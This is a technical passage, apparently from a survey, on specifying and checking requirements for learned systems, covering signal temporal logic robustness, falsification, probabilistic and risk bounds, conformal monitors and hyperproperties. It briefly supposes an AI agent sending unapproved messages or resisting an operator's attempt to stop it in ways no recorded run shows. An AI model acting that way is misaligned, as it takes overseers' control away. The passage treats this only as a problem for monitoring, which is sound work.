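The language leaves out the values of a network's individual neurons because no known rule connects them to what the network recognizes. Its predicates refer instead to the network's outputs, such as an object's type, the corners of its bounding box and the reported confidence. Bensalem and colleagues apply the language to automated valet parking and to a system that controls anesthetic doses. Because the language includes data and quantifiers, they give up comprehensive automatic verification, but they can still test and monitor systems.

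Timing is easy to get wrong, as some of their formulas show. In English, one rule is that a moving car must not have identified a stop sign in the last 0.3 seconds. The formula instead forbids the car to have kept moving since it identified a sign *more* than 0.3 seconds ago. If the car identifies a sign once and doesn't stop, then 0.2 seconds later it violates only the English rule, and 0.5 seconds later it violates only the formula. Neither version is practical, because stopping from 10 m/s in 0.3 seconds would take a deceleration of about 33 m/s².

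Another rule allows a detector to miss an object in at most one of every X frames. The formula requires that, before any miss, the previous X − 1 frames were all correct. But a formula that starts with ⊖ ("previous") is always false at the first step, just as one that starts with "next" is always false at the last. If X is 30, any miss in the first 29 frames therefore violates the formula, even if it is the only miss in the run.

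### Amounts, probabilities and comparisons

Every formula in these logics has a yes-or-no result. A car that passes one centimeter from a pedestrian satisfies "never touch a pedestrian" just as fully as one that passes three meters away. With arithmetic, a formula can set a minimum distance, but the result still doesn't show by how much the car met or missed it.

The logics also cannot express how likely something is. The requirement "The agent sends an unapproved message in fewer than one session in 10,000" describes the distribution of sessions, so no single session can satisfy or violate it.

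Other requirements compare runs. Whether a loan assistant would have given the same answer to an applicant with a different name depends on a second run, which isn't in the trace. Similarly, Bensalem and colleagues require that a small disturbance to an image not change whether the detector finds a pedestrian. Their formula quantifies over pairs of images, but the car's record contains only the image the camera took. To check the requirement, someone has to alter the image and run the detector again.

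## Writing requirements about measured quantities over time

A logic has to work with the measurements themselves to show by how much a car kept or missed a minimum distance. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković introduced in 2004, works with measurements of continuously varying quantities, such as voltage, distance and speed. Its predicates are inequalities on those quantities, and its temporal operators apply over specified time intervals.

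### Inequalities and intervals

A signal gives the value of every measured quantity at every moment. A predicate has the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x stands for the values at one moment and f can be any real-valued function. For example, "at least 5 meters away" becomes d − 5 ≥ 0, where d is the distance in meters. The interval on an operator is measured from the current moment, so G[0,30](speed < 120) requires the speed to stay below 120 for the next 30 seconds. F[0,30] p requires p to be true at some point in those 30 seconds, and p U[2,5] q requires q to be true at some point between 2 and 5 seconds from now, with p true until then. STL has no "next" operator because continuous time has no next moment.

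One of Maler and Ničković's examples describes how a signal x should settle. Its absolute value must always stay below 6. Whenever a trigger rises, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300:

G(|x| < 6) ∧ G(rise → F[0,600] G[0,300](|x| < 1)).

Nested time intervals add up, so a monitor may have to wait 900 time units after a trigger before it can determine whether the signal settled as required.

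### The robustness value

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, replaced the yes-or-no result with a number, working in a closely related logic. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated the definition for STL. The robustness value ρ of a formula at time t follows from the values of its parts:

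| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)), the margin |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the maximum, for t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, ·) from t up to t′ |

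Donzé and Maler point out that this changes little. If true is +1 and false is −1, "and" is already a minimum, "or" a maximum and "not" a change of sign. Only the first row of the table is new, because it keeps the size of the margin instead of just its sign.

Fainekos and Pappas proved that a signal satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. A value of zero is inconclusive because it doesn't record whether the boundary itself counts as acceptable. They also proved that if the value is r, any other signal that differs from the original by less than |r| at every moment also satisfies the formula, or also violates it. This holds because taking a minimum, taking a maximum or changing sign never makes an error larger. If every margin shifts by less than |r|, the result also shifts by less than |r|, so it can't reach zero.

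Suppose a delivery robot must always stay at least 5 meters from a person and must at some point slow to 0.5 m/s or less. It records four readings each of distance and speed.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 9 | 7 | 5.5 | 8 | |
| Margin, d − 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | minimum: 0.5 |
| Speed (m/s) | 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | |
| Margin, 0.5 − v | −2.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | maximum: 0.2 |

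The robot satisfies both requirements, and the value for their conjunction is the smaller number, 0.2. The robot therefore satisfies both even if each distance is wrong by almost 0.2 m and each speed by almost 0.2 m/s.

The margin can also cover the gaps between readings, and Fainekos and Pappas derive general conditions for when it does. If the readings are one second apart and the distance can change at up to 3 m/s, it could have fallen to 4.75 m between the second and third readings without the record showing it. With readings every 0.1 seconds, the distance is never more than 0.15 m below the nearest reading, so a lowest reading of 5.5 m would guarantee that the robot kept the required distance the whole time.

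The robustness value sometimes understates the true margin. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The two ranges together cover everything from −2 to 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 in either direction without violating the requirement. But the robustness value is only 1, because each range alone gives a margin of 1. The same signal gets a value of 0 for the requirement "x is at least 0 or at most 0", even though every signal satisfies it.

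### Where the number misleads

The robot's value of 0.2 is the smaller of 0.5 meters and 0.2 meters per second, which aren't comparable. If the engineers record speed in km/h, the speed margin becomes 0.72. The distance margin is then the smaller one, so the conjunction's value rises to 0.5. If they record distance in kilometers instead, the value drops to 0.0005. The robot's behavior is the same in each case. Changing the units can change which requirement determines the value, but not the value's sign.

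Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. Their example requires a car's speed to exceed 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The score at each moment is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 30, that is the larger of 1,000 and 10, so the speed has no effect on the score. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour makes the imbalance 60 times worse. A high score also needn't mean good driving. A parked car with its engine off satisfies the requirement vacuously and scores 4,000, the highest possible. Zhang and colleagues report that most specifications in industry have this form, in which a trigger calls for a response.

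Another weakness is that a single moment determines the whole value. The robot would have received the same 0.5 for distance if it had stayed 5.5 m from the person throughout. Donzé and Maler show the same effect for "eventually" with three signals that must become positive within an interval. One is positive for most of the interval, another spikes briefly, and the last becomes positive just before the interval ends. All three reach the same peak, so they get the same value, although a slight delay would make the last one fail. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes.

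This dependence on one moment also causes a problem for planning software. A planner that improves a route by small steps often uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in each reading affects the value. Of the robot's eight readings, only the third speed reading affects the 0.2. The gradient with respect to the other seven is zero, so it gives no direction for improving them. Where two margins tie for the minimum, the gradient doesn't exist. Planners can avoid gradients by encoding the formula as a mixed-integer program, but Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that each "eventually" then needs a yes-or-no variable for every time point in its interval. An interval of ten seconds at ten readings per second needs about 100 variables, and solving time can grow exponentially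 with the number of variables.

### Smoothing, averaging and normalizing

One remedy is to replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

max(a₁, …, aₘ) ≈ (1/β) ln(exp(βa₁) + … + exp(βaₘ)).

Every reading now affects the result, and a larger β brings it closer to the true maximum. The approximation is always too high, by up to (ln m)/β, so the theorem about signs no longer holds. Suppose the robot never slows below 0.6 m/s and all four speed margins are −0.1. With β = 10, the smoothed value is −0.1 + (ln 4)/10, or about +0.04, even though the robot violated the requirement. As Mehdipour and colleagues explain, a positive smoothed value proves satisfaction only above a threshold, here about 0.14. Setting β to 100 gives −0.086, which has the right sign, but the largest margin then dominates the gradient again. The matching approximation of the minimum is always too low, so it can't make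 a violated requirement look satisfied.

Averaging makes every moment count. A plain average also breaks the theorem, because good moments can cancel out a violation: distances of 9, 7, 4 and 8 m have an average margin of 2 m even though the robot came too close once. Mehdipour and colleagues avoid this with separate rules for satisfaction and violation. They first rescale every signal to run from −1 to 1. For "and" and "always", if all n parts have positive scores η₁, …, ηₙ, the combined score is

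((1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)…(1 + ηₙ))^(1/n) − 1.

If any part is zero or negative, the combined score is the average of all the parts, with each positive part counted as zero, so positive parts can't offset negative ones.

If the robot's distances can range from 0 to 20 m, each margin becomes a fraction of 20 m. The distances 9, 7, 5.5 and 8 then score about 0.117, while four readings of 5.5 m score only 0.025. Replacing the 5.5 in the first set with 4 gives −0.0125, so the sign is still correct. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the method to continuous-time signals and preserves the theorem about signs.

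This score jumps where smoothness matters most for planning. As the robot's closest reading falls toward 5 m, the score approaches 0.11, then drops to 0 at exactly 5 m. The score also no longer measures how large an error would change the verdict. The robot's score of 0.117 corresponds to more than 2 m of distance, but an error of just over 0.5 m in one reading would be enough for a violation. Mehdipour and colleagues argue that planning for a high score produces routes that withstand disturbances better. That may be true, but the score doesn't guarantee it for any particular route.

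Rescaling removes the units, but engineers still have to choose the ranges. If they set the distance range to 0 to 200 m instead of 0 to 20 m, a given distance counts for a tenth as much relative to speed.

Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) use another averaged measure in a controller that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. If the formula contains no "or", which limits the requirements it can express, each planning step becomes a convex quadratic program, a type of problem that standard solvers handle quickly.

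### Searching for a violation

In falsification, the robustness value can guide the search for an input that makes the value negative. For a car, the input might be the driver's use of the throttle and brake over 30 seconds. The search program simulates the system on an input, computes the robustness value of the resulting run and uses the values so far to choose an input likely to give a lower one. It stops when the value is negative or its budget runs out. If the speed must stay below 120, for example, runs that peak at 90 and 115 both pass, with values of 30 and 5, but the second run is closer to a violation, so its input is the better one to vary next. The program only needs to run the system and observe the output, so the controller can be a neural network.

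The scale problem can mislead the search, because it hides progress on the quantity with smaller values. Zhang and colleagues therefore have their program work on one requirement at a time, instead of combining the values of two requirements joined by "and" or "or". The program chooses between them with an algorithm for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the slot machine that pays best. The algorithm favors the requirement on which the search is making more progress relative to that requirement's own earlier values, so the units largely cancel out. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference. The method also outperformed Breach, an established falsification tool, on existing benchmarks that suffer little from the scale problem.

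*Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) approaches the scale problem with constrained optimization. It also applies falsification to ¬φ to find an input that achieves a goal φ, since any input that violates ¬φ satisfies φ.

In *Testing "it" in an open world assumption*, Fainekos (2023) presents results from simulated driving tests he ran with Hekmatnejad and Hoxha. The tests used a no-collision requirement and the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules, which the company Mobileye proposed for deciding when an automated car is to blame for an accident. Fainekos doesn't say in the slides whether the car's controller was learned.

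| Test set | Scenarios | Violated no-collision requirement | Violated RSS rules | Violated RSS rules without an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial comparison | 1,000 | 60% | 23% | 19 |
| Search for collisions | 1,000 | 98% | 60% | 20 |
| Search for RSS violations | 350 | 85% | 16% | 1 |

In the search for collisions, the car crashed and broke the RSS rules in about 580 runs, and crashed without breaking them in about 400. This supports Fainekos's point that "never crash" is too simple a requirement. The case for searching directly for RSS violations is less clear. Fainekos describes the resulting scenarios as more relevant, but the car broke the rules in a much smaller share of those runs than in the search for collisions.

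A formula can also direct the search toward failures of a learned component. Fainekos gives a requirement, from work by Tuncali and colleagues, that the car not crash within five seconds of both misestimating its position by a large amount and failing to detect a visible object. To violate this requirement, the search has to produce both perception errors and a crash. A simulator makes such tests possible because it provides the true position of every object.

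A search that finds no violation doesn't rule one out, but for some learned controllers, software can check every case up to a time limit. Fainekos describes a method by Hashemi and colleagues that relies on the identity

min(a, b) = ½(a + b − |a − b|).

A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so networks built from these units can compute absolute values exactly. The last layers of a larger network, which also contains the controller and a model of the car, can therefore compute the robustness value. Existing tools can bound that network's output over a set of starting states, and if the lower bound is positive, the modeled car satisfies the formula from all of them. The method requires a suitable model of everything in the loop, including perception and the car's surroundings.

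For other systems, Fainekos recommends Part-X, a program that divides the input space into regions and estimates what share of the space leads to violations. It can do this even if no test has found a violation, in which case plain random sampling would estimate zero. The estimate doesn't measure how often violations occur on the road. If inputs that cause violations make up 1% of the space, they could arise every day or almost never, depending on how people drive.

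## Writing requirements with probabilities and risk limits

A system meets a requirement that something never happen only if none of its possible runs contains a violation, and a learned system nearly always has a run that does. Suppose a car's detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of a million. At ten frames per second, it would miss once every 28 hours on average while a pedestrian is in view. Language models have the same problem because they usually pick each word at random from a distribution that gives every word some probability. Training and instructions can make a model very unlikely to send an email without approval, but they can't reduce the probability to exactly zero.

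"Never" is a sensible requirement for actions that software can intercept, because a monitor can block them. For outcomes that depend on perception, physics or other people, engineers instead limit how often or how badly the system may violate the requirement.

### Bounding the probability of a collision

Hansson and Jonsson introduced probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, in 1994. It replaces CTL's quantifiers, "all futures" and "at least one future", with a probability. The formula

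P≤0.001 [F≤100 collision]

requires the probability of a collision within the next 100 steps to be at most 0.001. To check it, software needs a Markov chain: a list of the system's states with the probability of moving from each state to every other. Those probabilities may depend only on the current state.

Take a car that is either clear of other traffic or too close to it. At each step a clear car has a 1% chance of getting too close. A car that is too close has a 0.1% chance of colliding and otherwise becomes clear again. Let pₖ be the probability of a collision within k steps for a clear car, and qₖ the same for a car that is too close. Both are zero when k = 0, and after that

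pₖ = 0.99 pₖ₋₁ + 0.01 qₖ₋₁ and qₖ = 0.999 pₖ₋₁ + 0.001.

Repeating this 100 times gives p₁₀₀ ≈ 0.00098, so a clear car just satisfies the formula. Without the 100-step limit it would fail, because the car keeps getting too close and runs the same small risk each time, so it eventually collides with probability 1. A probability bound on a system that keeps running is meaningful only if it states the time span or distance it covers.

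If some choices, such as what other drivers do, have no known probabilities, the model becomes a Markov decision process, and the bound must hold whatever those choices are.

The probabilities in the chain are the weak point for a learned system because engineers have to estimate them from tests. If the true chance of colliding when too close is 0.12% instead of 0.1%, the formula is false. The assumption that only the current state matters is also doubtful unless the state includes the weather, since fog that hides one car will probably hide the next.

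### Probabilities inside the predicates

*Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2015) deals with systems that have uncertain information about their surroundings. In its probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL), a predicate is true when the probability that its condition holds, given the data so far, exceeds 1 − ε. Control engineers call this kind of requirement a chance constraint. "Always", "eventually" and "until" work as in ordinary STL.

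Sadigh and Kapoor give the example of a small drone that must fly under a ceiling whose position it has to learn from its sensors. At every moment, the drone must have a 95% probability of being in free space. To simplify, suppose the data put the ceiling at 3 m, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.2 m. The drone must then stay at least 1.645 standard deviations below that estimate, at or below about 2.67 m. If further readings cut the standard deviation to 0.05 m, it may rise to 2.92 m. For normal distributions and linear predicates, Sadigh and Kapoor show that the constraint is convex, which makes planning much easier.

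The 95% figure is only as reliable as the drone's estimate of the ceiling's position. In the simulation, the initial estimate put the ceiling too high, and a drone that never updated it would have crashed. The 95% also applies to each moment separately. If the errors were independent, a drone that was 95% safe at each of 20 moments would have only a 36% chance of being safe at all of them. Errors about a fixed ceiling tend to occur together, so the real chance would be higher, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much higher. To ensure at least a 95% chance of safety across all 20 moments, the engineers could limit the risk at each to 0.25%.

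In this logic, a statement and its negation can both be false. If the drone is 60% confident that a spot is free, neither "free" nor "occupied" reaches 95%, so both are false. A rule to turn back if the spot is occupied would let the drone fly on, while a rule to turn back unless the spot is free would make it turn back.

### Three ways to limit risk

A limit on the chance of violation ignores how bad a violation is. Suppose engineers test two controllers against a speed limit, with 100 runs each. Controller A exceeds the limit in one run, by 50 km/h, and controller B exceeds it in two runs, by 0.1 km/h each time. In all the remaining runs, both peak 2 km/h below the limit.

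| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with a violation | 1% | 2% |
| Mean robustness value | 1.48 | 1.96 |
| Mean of the worst 2% of runs | −24 | −0.1 |

A requirement of at most 1% violations accepts A and rejects B, although most passengers would prefer B.

B has the lower expected cost, taken here as the mean of the negated robustness value. But good runs can offset bad ones in this average. If A's ordinary runs peaked 3 km/h below the limit instead of 2, its mean robustness would rise to 2.47 and A would have the lower expected cost, even though its bad runs would still exceed the limit by 50 km/h.

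Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst cases, and it clearly distinguishes the two controllers. A's worst two runs have values of −50 and 2, which average −24. Plain value at risk is the cost at the cutoff and does not count anything beyond it. At the 99% level, it is −2 for A and 0.1 for B, so A ranks better by this measure, because its one terrible run lies just past the cutoff.

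### Measuring the risk of learned controllers

*STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (Lindemann, Matni and Pappas, 2021) applied such measures to the robustness values of STL formulas. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to continuous time and to CVaR. Because the robustness value can understate a signal's true margin but not overstate it, the computed risk is conservative. The 2022 method also lets users convert robustness into another cost, such as money, because a shortfall in meters or km/h doesn't directly measure harm.

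In one test, four neural networks each steered a simulated car through a double left turn 1,000 times. The car had to stay within 2.25 m of its path. One network, trained to imitate an expert controller, satisfied this requirement in 97.5% of runs. Another, trained to keep the car inside a learned safe region, satisfied it in only 86.3%, yet had better mean robustness, at about 0.56 m against 0.43 m. Its violations occurred in the first few seconds. After ten seconds it satisfied the requirement in every run and beat the imitation network on every measure. Mean robustness was also a poor guide on a further requirement, to recover promptly from large errors. The two networks' means were nearly equal, but one satisfied the requirement in 97.4% of runs and the other in 70.3%.

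CVaR was hard to estimate. For the worst 15% of the imitation network's runs, the 99% confidence bounds on the mean cost were −2.35 and 1.44. Lindemann and colleagues had already clipped all costs to between −2.25 and 1.25, so these bounds exclude no possible value. They call the estimate very conservative and drop CVaR for the remaining requirements. Their value-at-risk bounds are tighter, but with 1,000 runs the formula adds about 5 percentage points to the level. At the 95% level, the result exceeds 100%, so the formula can't support the 95% upper bounds that the paper also reports.

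### How much evidence a bound needs

Showing that a system meets even a simple bound on the chance of failure takes many test runs. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. After 100 such runs, the bound is still about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that a system meets the requirement of fewer than one unapproved email in 10,000 sessions takes about 30,000 sessions without a failure.

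Testing against a limit of one failure per million hours takes about three million hours without a failure. A hundred cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years to complete those hours. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. Strictly speaking, retraining the network means starting the test again from zero, because the old hours describe a different system.

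Simulation makes it easy to accumulate test hours, but the resulting bound applies to the simulator. The simulated runs must also resemble those in actual use, since a million repetitions of one easy route provide little evidence about other roads.

### Conformal prediction

A monitor may need to predict during a run whether the car is going to violate a formula. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the errors of past predictions into a margin for the next one. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies it directly to the robustness value. In the basic method, engineers collect n calibration runs that they didn't use to train the predictor. For each run they compute the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness, which shows how far the prediction was too optimistic. They sort these errors and take the k-th smallest,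 where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and δ is the error rate they will accept. With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 m and the monitor predicts a robustness of 2 m for a new run, the lower limit is 0.8 m. The actual value will fall below such limits in at most 5% of runs.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the runs is equally likely. The new run's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The predictor can be any neural network, and a poor one only makes the margin wider. But with 99 calibration runs, δ can't be below 1%, and a δ of one in a million would need 999,999 runs.

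The 95% is also an average over all conditions, so the limits could fail far more often in snow.

Exchangeability fails when deployment differs from calibration. If the calibration runs come from clear days and the new run from fog, the new run's error will probably be larger than most of the calibration errors. This failure can be hard to notice. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes a system whose coverage guarantee failed when it moved from synthetic to real images. For many of the affected images, the set of possible poses looked valid but left out the true one.

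Researchers have several remedies, each with its own assumption. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give more weight to calibration runs that resemble deployment. They use this method to calibrate learned formulas that classify runs. They have to estimate the weights, and weighting cannot make up for kinds of runs missing from the calibration data. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) widen the margin to cover any shift up to a stated size, but they acknowledge that the size may not be known exactly.

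*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the margin during operation, widening it after each miss and narrowing it after each success. This meets the target error rate for any data, but only as a long-run average. With a target of 10% and an adjustment rate of 0.01, the theorem they rely on allows an error rate of 19% after 1,000 steps, and the misses could all come when they are most dangerous. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has the true positions of the car and all obstacles.

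In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) put a conformal monitor inside a shield for a learned controller that sets the throttle of a simulated F-16. In their hardest test, airspeed had to stay within 2% of its target for the last five seconds, despite sensor noise, delays, a throttle cap and an altered aerodynamic model. The controller alone succeeded in 60% of runs. A limit on how fast the throttle could change raised this to 75%, and the conformal shield raised it to 95%.

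The experiment doesn't support Beirami and Islam's claim of a "strong probabilistic safety guarantee". They calibrated the shield under normal conditions, so exchangeability fails in the runs that matter, where conditions have shifted. They also set δ to 0.30, which would let 30% of the one-step predictions miss even without a shift. The 95% comes from 20 test runs with one failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 22%. The shield very likely helped, though its lead of four runs over the simple throttle limit could be chance.

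### Who sets the number, and who bears the risk

None of these methods determines what risk is acceptable. The 95% in the drone example and the 70% in the F-16 shield are settings for demonstrations. A product's developer knows best what the system can achieve but benefits from a loose limit. A regulator can impose a stricter one but depends largely on the developer's evidence. After an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board stressed the need for risk management requirements for road tests, as Lindemann and colleagues note. Pedestrians, who have the most at stake, usually have no part in deciding what risk is acceptable.

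A failure rate that is low for one user can also produce many failures across all users. If an assistant sends one unapproved email per 10,000 sessions, someone who starts three sessions a day can expect one about every nine years. If a million people use the assistant that much, it sends 300 a day, and some of the harm falls on people who have never used it.

A more serious objection is that a small overall bound may not show who bears the risk. Suppose a fleet has one collision per million hours of driving, does a tenth of its driving at night, and has all its collisions then. People who walk at night face a rate of ten collisions per million hours, while those who walk only by day face none. CVaR doesn't reveal this because it ranks runs by severity, regardless of who was hurt.

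One remedy is to state a separate bound for each group, but each bound needs its own evidence. Showing that the fleet has at most one collision per million hours at night takes three million night hours without a collision, and this fleet would have to drive 30 million hours in total to collect them. A separate bound for a smaller group, such as wheelchair users at night, would require even more driving.

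## Writing requirements that compare runs or involve several agents

An engineer can check a limit on the collision rate by examining each run separately and counting those that contain a collision. This method doesn't work for requirements that compare runs, such as equal treatment of loan applicants, because no run is acceptable or unacceptable by itself. It also doesn't show whether an operator can stop an agent, because the agent may be able to resist in ways that don't appear in any recorded run.

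### Why one run isn't enough

Suppose an assistant knows whether its user is ill, and a colleague asks whether the user will attend a meeting. The answer must reveal nothing about the user's health. In one run, the user is ill and the assistant declines the meeting. This tells the colleague that the user is ill if the assistant declines only in that case, but reveals nothing if it declines every meeting.

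No set of acceptable traces can express this requirement. An assistant that always accepts meets the requirement, so the set must contain "ill, accept" and "well, accept". An assistant that always declines also meets it, so the set must contain "ill, decline" and "well, decline" too. The set then contains every possible trace, so the leaking assistant would also count as acceptable.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) solves this by applying requirements to a system's whole set of traces. A trace property is a set of traces. A hyperproperty is a set of trace sets, and each trace set in it describes one acceptable system. A system with trace set T satisfies the hyperproperty H when T ∈ H. In the example, H contains the trace sets of the two constant assistants but not the set {"ill, decline", "well, accept"}. The paper's other main example is a limit on the mean response time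 over all runs, where a slow run is acceptable only if enough other runs are fast.

Removing some of a system's possible traces can make it violate a hyperproperty, though not a trace property, since all the remaining traces were already acceptable. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is. If a programmer makes the system always output the secret bit, every remaining trace was possible before, but the output now reveals the secret. Turning off a language model's random sampling also removes possible traces, so a secrecy requirement needs checking again afterwards.

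### Naming the runs in a formula

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, which is LTL with names for traces. A formula begins with quantifiers such as ∀π ("for every trace π") and ∃π′ ("there is a trace π′"), and a subscript on each predicate shows which trace it describes. CTL also quantifies over paths, but each new quantifier discards the previous path, so a formula can't compare the two paths.

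Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982 for computers that people with different security clearances share. Removing every command from users with high clearance must leave what the other users see unchanged. When all runs proceed in step, a close variant is

∀π ∃π′ G(dummy_π′ ∧ public_π = public_π′).

For every run π, there must be a run π′ in which a fixed dummy value replaces the secret input and everything an outsider enters or sees stays the same. If the dummy value is "well", the leaking assistant violates the formula because it never declines when the user is well. Clarkson and colleagues call this variant noninference. The original definition deletes commands instead of replacing them, which moves later events earlier in the run. For that definition, Clarkson and colleagues give a longer formula that compares runs differing by one secret command.

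Another version, observational determinism, requires any two runs that start with the same public input to have the same public output throughout:

∀π ∀π′ (in_π = in_π′ → G(out_π = out_π′)).

Neither formula works well for a system that makes random choices. An assistant that flips a coin to decide about each meeting reveals nothing, but it violates observational determinism. An assistant that declines 99% of the time when the user is ill and 1% of the time when the user is well satisfies noninference, since both answers are always possible. A language model that samples its words can give any answer, so it satisfies noninference whatever it leaks and violates observational determinism whatever it hides. A useful requirement would compare the probabilities of the answers. HyperLTL can't do that, although later logics can. (Information-flow controls for language-model agents take another route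 and track data outside the model.)

Noninterference can also be too strict. A password checker has to reveal whether a password is correct, so Clarkson and colleagues give a formula that compares only runs in which the check had the same result. The traces must also record everything the outsider can observe, including how long the program runs. They describe a program that counts down from a secret number and always produces the same output, but anyone who times it can estimate the number.

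### Close inputs, close outputs

Fairness and robustness requirements often compare two runs in the same way. In *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) describes individual fairness as the requirement that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. (Group fairness instead compares outcomes across populations.) For a network f it can be written

∀x ∀x′ (d(x, x′) ≤ ε → D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ),

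where d measures how far apart two inputs are and D does the same for outputs. For a loan system, x and x′ are applications and f gives a risk rating. For an image classifier, the formula requires that small changes to an image not change the result much.

Local robustness fixes x, for example as one photograph of a stop sign, and lets only x′ vary. Seshia classifies this as a trace property because, with x fixed in the requirement, a tester can judge every other image separately.

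This difference matters for systems that give yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a lender counts two applicants as similar if their incomes differ by at most $100 and they are otherwise alike, and requires similar applicants to receive the same decision. Then someone earning $20,000 must receive the same decision as someone earning $20,100, who must receive the same decision as someone earning $20,200, and so on up to $200,000, so the lender can't take income into account at all. Applying the requirement to a risk rating avoids this, because the rating may change by up to δ at each of the 1,800 steps. Local robustness also avoids it, as long as nobody requires it for inputs near a decision boundary.

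The logic doesn't define the distance d, and most of the disagreement about fairness is about what d should be. If d treats applicants with different postcodes as dissimilar, the formula doesn't protect people whom the lender rejects because of where they live. If d ignores postcodes, the lender can't use them even where they predict repayment. A narrower requirement, which needs no distance, is that changing only the applicant's name must leave the decision unchanged. It guarantees less, because a network can often infer from the rest of the application what the name would have revealed.

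For images, obvious measures of distance conflict with what people see. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high fills 1,000 of the 600,000 pixels in a 1,000 by 600 picture, or about 0.17%. Counting changed pixels would therefore treat painting her out as a tiny change, but moving the camera slightly as an enormous one. Measuring the largest change to any single pixel would correctly treat painting her out as a large change, but would still treat the camera movement as large too. Seshia suggests measuring distance between scenes, using properties such as the positions of the cars and the light, and turning each scene into an image with a graphics program. The measure then reflects what matters on the road, if the generated images resemble those from a real camera.

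### What it costs to check

Rozier's basic test for a formula is to check that it and its negation can each be true, but software can't always do this for HyperLTL. Finkbeiner (2025) explains in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of the form ∀∃, whether some set of traces satisfies it. Noninference has this form. The negation of a ∀∃ formula has the form ∃∀, for which the problem is decidable, so software can still check that the negation can be true.

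Checking a formula against a given finite system is always possible in principle. If all the quantifiers are universal, as in observational determinism, software can run two copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary LTL formula on the pair. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes this as no harder than checking LTL. That is true of the complexity class, but if the original system has 1,000 states, the paired system can have up to a million.

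Formulas that alternate between "for every" and "there is" are harder to check, because the software must find a suitable matching run for every run. Finkbeiner reports that each further alternation adds another exponential to the complexity. Clarkson and colleagues knew of no security policy that needs more than one alternation, so the worst cases may rarely arise. But their 2014 prototype took up to about ten seconds on systems of at most 10 states and didn't scale to 1,000. Later tools avoid the most computationally demanding steps by searching only to a fixed depth, or by treating the quantifiers as players in a game who build their runs one step at a time. Either method can fail to reach an answer the full algorithm would find.

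Monitoring is also difficult, because a monitor checking observational determinism across sessions has to compare each new session with the earlier ones. After 10,000 sessions, there are about 50 million pairs to compare, though Finkbeiner describes data structures that reduce the work. For noninference, a monitor that only watches sessions can never report a definite violation, because the missing matching session might still occur later.

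### Two agents trained from one formula

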